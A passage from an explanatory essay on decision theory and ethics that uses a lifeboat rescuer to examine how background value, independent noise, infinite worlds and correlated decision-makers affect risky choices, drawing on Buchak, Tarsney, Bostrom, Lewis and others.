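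Even the exponential function can lead an agent to a plainly worse choice when applied only to differences. Suppose a ship is equally likely to sink near the north harbour or the south harbour. The only lifeboat is in the north, where it would save 100 people. If it is moved south, it would save 101 people in the south and nobody in the north. Moving the boat replaces an even chance of saving 100 people with an even chance of saving 101.

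But compared with leaving the boat alone, moving it means 100 fewer survivors if the ship sinks in the north and 101 more if it sinks in the south. With g(x) = 1 − e^(−x/100), these differences have values of −1.72 and 0.64, which average −0.54, so she leaves the boat where it is. If she applied the same function to the total number of survivors, she would move it. Beckstead and Thomas mention the proposal to evaluate only the difference one makes, and refer to objections by Hilary Greaves and colleagues that they think apply to every timid view. The proposal is hard to accept for someone who cares about how many people survive because, as in the lifeboat case, it can make her turn down a better chance for them to avoid the possibility that her own intervention did harm.

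## Uncertain, infinite and choice-dependent backgrounds

The rescuer can ignore 10^20 distant lives if she maximises the expected value of a sum and the expected value of those lives is finite and the same whatever she does. But some theories of choice do not maximise an expectation, the universe may contain infinite value, and some distant events may be correlated with her choice.

### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

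Some decision theorists think it can be rational to give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. In the rank-dependent theories that economists use, and in the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on her chance of getting at least that much.

Suppose a risk-weighted rescuer weights each possible improvement by the square of its chance. An even chance of saving 12 people is then worth 0 + (½)² × 12 = 3, so she prefers to save 5 people for certain. If the rest of the world holds a known amount of value B, the worst outcome rises by B but the possible improvement is still 12. The options are then worth B + 5 for the certain rescue and B + 3 for the gamble, so she makes the same choice.

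Now suppose that B is equally likely to be 0, 100, 200 or 300, independently of the gamble. Saving 5 for certain leads to a total of 5, 105, 205 or 305, which is worth

5 + 100 × [(¾)² + (½)² + (¼)²] = 92.5.

The gamble leads to one of eight equally likely totals, from 0 to 312. The steps between them are alternately 12 and 88, so it is worth

12 × [(⅞)² + (⅝)² + (⅜)² + (⅛)²] + 88 × [(¾)² + (½)² + (¼)²] = 92.75.

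She now gambles, although she has learned nothing about the gamble itself. In general, if B has n equally likely values at least 12 units apart, the gamble is worth as much to her as a sure gain of 6 − 3/n.

| Possible sizes of the background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain as good as the gamble | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.97 |

When she knows the size of the background, losing the gamble gives the worst possible total. But if the background could be any of a hundred sizes, losing hardly changes where the total ranks among the possibilities, so her special concern for the worst totals has little effect on her choice.

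An expected-utility maximiser who ignores known changes in wealth also ignores independent risks that average zero, and vice versa. Mu and colleagues prove that neither property implies the other for preferences in general. For bounded gambles, they also identify every rule that respects stochastic dominance and ignores all independent background risks. Such a rule values a gamble at a weighted average of the sure amounts that agents with various exponential utility functions would accept in place of it, including the limiting cases of agents who are risk-neutral or look only at the best or worst outcome.

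### When even a certain amount matters

*Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) describes agents whose preferences may change when the same amount is added to every outcome. The model concerns bets with unknown probabilities, such as a bet that a ball drawn from an urn is red when nobody knows how many of the balls are red. The agent gives each event a weight, and the weights for red and not red may add to less than one, which makes her wary of betting on either. Ozbek lets these weights depend on how well off she is, measured by the sure utility she considers as good as her whole prospect.

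Suppose utilities run from 0 to 100, and the weight on red is 0.3 + 0.002v, where v is this sure utility. She can have 15 units for certain or bet on red for 40. If she starts from 0, the bet's value solves

v = 40 × (0.3 + 0.002v),

which gives v = 13.0, so she takes the 15 units. If she starts from 50, the equation becomes v = 50 + 40 × (0.3 + 0.002v) and gives 67.4. The certain option is worth 65, so she now bets on red.

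Ozbek proves that, in this model, adding the same certain amount always leaves choices unchanged only if the weights are the same at every level. Relabelling the utilities does not affect choices, because the weights move to the new labels. An agent whose weights differ between levels therefore has representation invariance without background independence, like the logarithmic agent.

Ozbek cites an experiment by Baillon and Placido (2019) that found evidence that people become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off. This gives economists a reason to use such a model to describe behaviour, but it doesn't show that the rescuer should take more chances when people in other galaxies are doing well.

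### The theorem about independent noise

The risk-weighted rescuer acted more like someone who maximises the expected number of lives when she was less certain about the background. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, proved a much more general result. If gamble X has a higher average than gamble Y, and both averages are finite, there is an independent random amount Z such that X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z, meaning it is at least as likely to reach every level and more likely to reach some. With Z as the background, anyone who respects stochastic dominance must choose X over Y, however cautious they are about gambles considered alone.

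Let S be the world's total value if the rescuer saves 5 people for certain. If she instead gambles on saving 12, she is equally likely to add 7 to S or subtract 5 from it. For any level L, the gamble can raise the total to at least L if S is up to 7 units below L, and can drop it below L if S is at L or less than 5 units above it. So the gamble makes reaching L more likely whenever S is more likely to be in the 7 units below L than in the 5 units above it. This is the case if S is spread out so widely that its probability is almost uniform over those 12 units, because the interval below L is longer.

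Dominance requires this to be true at every L, however low. A normal distribution (bell curve) of any width fails this test. Far below its centre, its density grows by such a large factor from one unit to the next that a value is more likely to fall in the 5 units above L than in the 7 below.

A Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a constant proportion per unit on either side of a central peak, can pass the test. If its density falls in proportion to e^(−distance/ρ), the gamble dominates when

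e^(5/ρ) + e^(−7/ρ) < 2,

which is true when ρ is greater than about 17.7. The rescuer would then be 95% sure of the value of the rest of the universe to within 53 units either way. If she is any less sure than that, and her uncertainty has this shape, she should gamble.

Pomatto and colleagues build their noise from a normal distribution and a small component with thicker tails. For a bet that wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough, and 99% of that noise is normal. They point out that uncertainty about one's job or the value of one's house can be this large.

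The theorem is compatible with the fact that exponential agents ignore independent backgrounds, because they do so only when their expected utility is finite. An agent with utility −e^(−kT) prefers saving 5 people for certain to the gamble if k is greater than about 1/17.7. But if the background is spread widely enough for the gamble to dominate, the agent's expected utility is minus infinity under both options, so it no longer favours either. Mu and colleagues note more generally that thick tails can make an exponential agent's valuation infinite. According to Pomatto and colleagues, the expected value is the only rule that respects stochastic dominance and adds up over independent gambles once one includes thick-tailed gambles whose moments are all finite.

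If two gambles have the same average, adding suitable noise to both can make the one with the smaller variance better for everyone who dislikes risk. So with enough uncertainty of the right kind, everyone who dislikes risk would prefer saving 6 people for certain to an even chance of saving 12. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (2026) extends this to gambles that also have the same variance, comparing them by skewness and, if that is also equal, by successively higher moments.

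### Tarsney's stochastic dominance theory

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, discovered the effect independently and proposed a theory of choice based on it, in which an option is permissible if and only if no other option stochastically dominates it. Without a background, this theory allows someone to save 10 people with probability 0.51 instead of 1,000 with probability 0.5, which seems far too permissive. Tarsney argues that our uncertainty about the value of the universe removes most of this freedom.

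Suppose an act will cause one death with probability ½ and save two lives with probability p. Its expected value is positive if p is greater than 0.25. If the agent's uncertainty about the background follows a Laplace distribution, and she is 95% sure of its value to within 500 lives either way, the act dominates doing nothing once p is greater than about 0.25226, so she has almost no room to depart from expected value.

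She has much more latitude with long shots. If the act would save 2,000 lives instead of two, its expected value is positive when p exceeds 0.00025, but it dominates only when p exceeds about 0.0030, which is twelve times as large. Tarsney also compares saving one life for certain with a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number. If half of the agent's probability for the background lies in an interval w units wide, the long shot dominates only if its probability is roughly 1/w or more. Tarsney regards a billion as a conservative figure for w. A one-in-10^30 chance of saving 10^52 lives would then be optional, even though it saves 10^22 lives in expectation.

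Moving the whole distribution up by 10^20 units changes none of this, because it depends on how widely the distribution is spread. A wider spread also makes more long shots obligatory.

Tarsney gives several reasons to think that people's uncertainty can have tails thick enough for this. To have tails thinner than a Laplace distribution's, someone would have to be enormously more confident in one extreme total than in the total one unit further out, and nobody has evidence precise enough to justify that. If someone is unsure which distribution to use and gives any probability to a thick-tailed one, the combined distribution has thick tails too. Cosmologists also know of no upper limit on the size of the universe. On one prior that Tarsney takes from them, the probability that a finite universe exceeds a given size falls only a hundredfold when that size is multiplied by a thousand.

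Gambling on saving 12 people raises the chance of reaching every total, so there is no total that a cautious person is more likely to reach by saving 5 for certain. This holds even though the increase for any particular total is only about one in 10^20 if the background is spread over 10^20 units. She could still refuse the gamble if she cares about how many people she herself saves rather than the total value of the world, because the background does not affect that number.

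### Infinite expectations of finite worlds

The cosmological prior gives the universe an infinite expected size, although every size it allows is finite. If average welfare could be positive or negative, the expected value of the background is undefined, so one cannot compare options by their expected totals.

Mark Colyvan's relative expected value theory can still compare the options, because it takes the difference between their values in each possible state and then averages the differences. In the rescuer's case, the background is the same under both options in each state, so it cancels before the averaging. Gambling on 12 instead of saving 5 still makes an average difference of ½ × 7 − ½ × 5 = 1.

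In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell (2025) derives Colyvan's theory from a continuity assumption and more basic principles about real changes in outcomes, not relabelling. Replacing every outcome with one whose utility is shifted or stretched in the same way never changes which of two gambles is better, and turning every gain into an equal loss reverses the ranking. These principles are consistent with the standard axioms but do not follow from them.

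The principles can also give a value to a gamble that has no expected value. Consider a game that pays (−2)^n with probability 1/2^n, so that it has a ½ chance of −2, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of −8 and so on. The terms of its expected value are −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, which never settle on a sum. But the game is also an even chance of either −2 or the same game with every prize multiplied by −2. If its value is v, then

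v = ½ × (−2) + ½ × (−2v) = −1 − v,

so v = −½. Colyvan's theory alone cannot compare this game with a sure amount, because subtracting a constant from every prize leaves an average that is still undefined.

### Infinite worlds

A different problem arises if the universe contains infinite value. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, points out that the existence of infinitely many happy and unhappy people is a serious possibility in modern cosmology. Adding a finite amount to an infinite amount leaves it unchanged, so someone who compares only totals finds that the world is no better when the rescuer saves five people, or when anyone does any other finite good deed. Bostrom calls this threat infinitarian paralysis.

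The mistake resembles that of the computer that calculated 10^20 + 5 as 10^20, and subtracting before adding again avoids it. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan (1997) proposed comparing infinite worlds location by location, where the locations may be people, places or times. At each location, one subtracts the second world's value from the first's, then adds up the differences. The first world is better if, after enough locations, the sum stays above some positive number whichever locations one adds next. If infinitely many people have 2 units each in one world and 1 unit each in another, the sum grows without limit, so the first world is better although both totals are infinite. For the rescue, the sum reaches 250 once it includes the five people, and it stays there.

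This does not help when one world is better in infinitely many places and worse in infinitely many others. For example, in an endless line of galaxies, every galaxy east of Earth might gain 1 unit and every galaxy west of Earth lose 1. The sum then depends on the order in which one adds the gains and losses. A common response, which *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* describes as the leading one, is to add up value in a particular order, for example by expanding outwards from a starting point. But starting from Earth always gives 0, while starting three galaxies to the east gives a sum that settles at 6, and starting three galaxies to the west gives one that settles at −6.

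The ranking of two infinite worlds can also depend on whether the locations of value are times or people. *Infinite Utility* describes a sphere of suffering that expands through a universe of infinitely many happy people. It eventually reaches everyone, and each person it reaches suffers forever after. At any given time, though, only finitely many people are suffering and infinitely many are happy. In the mirror image of this world, a sphere of happiness expands through a suffering universe. The first world is better than the second if one compares them time by time, but worse if one compares them person by person.

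*Infinite Utilitarianism* explains why we cannot avoid these problems by ignoring where value is located and looking only at how much of it there is, unless we give up something else that seems obvious. If there is one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative, and everyone gains 1 unit, then everyone is better off, but there is still exactly one person at every level. So we must deny either that things improve when everyone gains or that it makes no difference who has which level of welfare. Vallentyne (2001), in *Infinite time*, gives a similar case with sequences of times. The sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … always has a higher running total than 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, although each is a rearrangement of the other.

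The rescuer does not have to resolve any of this, because she affects five people by finite amounts. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) argue that many ways of extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds imply that people who can affect, or predictably affect, only a finite part of the universe can reason as if only that part existed. But they also think our actions would have infinite predictable effects in some improbable physical scenarios, and that these scenarios remain a serious unsolved problem. A small chance of an infinite effect could outweigh every finite effect, and Bostrom counts this kind of fanaticism among the side effects of attempts to escape paralysis.

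### If all possible worlds exist

The philosopher David Lewis held that every possible world exists and is as real as ours. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), he considered the objection that this should make us indifferent to what we do. Whether the rescuer saves the five people or lets them drown, the opposite happens to people just like them in other worlds. She cannot change which worlds exist or how much good and evil they contain in total.

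This is worse than ordinary infinitarian paralysis, because comparing the differences between options no longer helps. When one counts all the worlds, everything is part of the background that the choice leaves unchanged, so there are no differences to compare.

Lewis replied that in ordinary morality we care about the people around us and about what we ourselves do, not about the sum of good over all possible worlds. The existence of victims in other worlds does not excuse creating victims in ours. On this view, the rescuer's foreground is what happens in her own world. The reply is harder to accept for a utilitarian who thinks everyone's welfare matters equally wherever they are, since on Lewis's theory the people in other worlds are just as real as we are. But such a utilitarian can treat the problem as a reason to doubt that all those worlds exist.

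### How much value is within reach

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that no decision can make an infinite difference unless our understanding of physics is badly wrong. Nothing travels faster than light, so the amount of matter people can reach grows no faster than the cube of time, and the expansion of the universe eventually stops this growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would grow by a factor of 10^860 in 100,000 years. But humanity could not leave the neighbourhood of the Milky Way by then, and the mass there would make only 4 × 10^40 human bodies.

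They also deny that "infinitely better" requires infinite numbers. Suppose someone would not trade a human life for any quantity of bananas. The Milky Way has enough mass for about 2 × 10^43 bananas, so valuing a life at 2 × 10^43 + 1 bananas represents this preference exactly.

Sandberg and Manheim argue that value beyond our reach is irrelevant to decisions, without claiming that the whole universe is finite. On this view, the difference between two options is finite even if both totals are infinite, and the location-by-location method needs a finite difference to rank them.

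They accept that there is some probability that physics allows infinite value. They suggest ignoring any possibility so improbable that no evidence obtainable in the universe could ever convince anyone of it. This hardly helps here, because the probability that our physics is mistaken about infinities is far higher than that.

### A bonus for every year

A constant cancels only if it adds the same total to every option, and a constant amount per year or per person may add different totals if the options differ in the number of years or people. Suppose a patient can choose a treatment that gives her 3 more years with a total welfare of 10, or one that gives her 5 more years with a total of 8. A new painkiller that adds 2 units to every year she lives would raise the totals to 16 and 18, so the second treatment would now have the higher total.

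| | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the painkiller | 10 | 8 |
| With the painkiller | 10 + 3 × 2 = 16 | 8 + 5 × 2 = 18 |
| A stranger gets 2 units a year for 10 years instead | 10 + 20 = 30 | 8 + 20 = 28 |

The painkiller makes the longer treatment better, since the patient gets its benefit for two more years. Any yearly bonus greater than 1 would do the same. The stranger's 20 units do not depend on which treatment the patient chooses, so they are background.

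The same is true when a choice affects how many people exist. Suppose one policy leads to 3 people with a total welfare of 16, and another leads to 5 people with a total of 18. Total utilitarianism favours the second policy. Critical-level utilitarianism with a threshold of 2 subtracts 6 from the first total and 10 from the second, leaving 10 and 8, so it favours the first. The threshold doesn't cancel when the numbers of people differ, so comparing the policies requires knowing where the zero of welfare is.

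### Correlated choices

In a large enough universe, there may be other people who think almost exactly as the rescuer does and face almost the same choice. She cannot affect them, but her decision may be evidence of theirs. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about, so it treats these people's choices as background. Under evidential decision theory, an act is as good as she should expect the world to be, given that she performs it, so anything correlated with her choice is part of the foreground, however distant.

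Suppose there are a million such people, and each is one percentage point more likely to go out and save five lives if the rescuer does. Going out is then worth 5 lives on the causal theory and 5 + 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 5 = 50,005 on the evidential theory. So on the evidential theory, a larger world with more people like her makes her choice more important, not less important as she feared.

It may still not change what she should do. If the others face the same choice between saving 5 people and gambling on 12, and their choices are correlated with hers in the same way, the evidential theory multiplies the value of both options by 10,001. The gamble still has the higher expected value, 60,006 to 50,005. The multiplication matters when she weighs these lives against something that is not multiplied, such as a special concern for her own comfort.

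It also matters when the two theories disagree. The usual example is Newcomb's problem, adapted here to saving lives. The rescuer finds an open crate containing medicine for 5 people and a sealed crate. A predictor who is right 90% of the time put medicine for 12 in the sealed crate if he expected her to leave the open one, and otherwise left it empty. On the causal theory, she should take both crates, because their contents are already fixed and taking both saves 5 more people either way. On the evidential theory, she should take only the sealed crate, because that has an expected value of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, while taking both has an expected value of 5 + 0.1 × 12 = 6.2.

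In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues argue that someone who is unsure which of the two theories is correct should hedge by considering how much is at stake under each. They also argue that correlated decision-makers raise the stakes only under the evidential theory, provided that the person cares about what happens to everyone.

In the crate example, the causal theory favours taking both crates by 5 lives, and the evidential theory favours leaving the open one by 4.6 lives. If the rescuer is alone, she should follow the evidential theory only if she gives that theory a probability of more than about 52%. If a million others face the same problem, and each is one percentage point more likely to leave the open crate if she does, the evidential stakes rise to about 46,005 lives while the causal stakes stay at 5. She should then leave the open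 crate even if she gives the evidential theory a probability of one in 9,000.

This depends on using the same unit for both theories. A common unit is easier to find here than with average and total utilitarianism, because both theories here count lives. But someone who wants the theories to have equal influence on each decision would rescale their stakes and remove the advantage. The argument also depends on the direction of the correlations. If more people tended to do the opposite of what the rescuer does than to do the same, leaving the open crate would be bad news about them, and the evidential theory would favour taking both.

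Correlations can also undo Sandberg and Manheim's limit on the value at stake, because they extend beyond the region that light can cross. In an infinite universe with infinitely many correlated decision-makers, even a very small probability that evidential decision theory is correct could outweigh any finite causal stakes. Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge that such theories could bring infinite value back into decisions, but object that people usually defend these theories by citing their better results in certain cases, so it would be "a bit perverse" to use them against the kind of consequentialism that justified them. An evidential decision theorist can answer that consequentialism is a claim about which outcomes are good, and that people who agree on that can still disagree about whether to choose an act for what it causes or for what it indicates.
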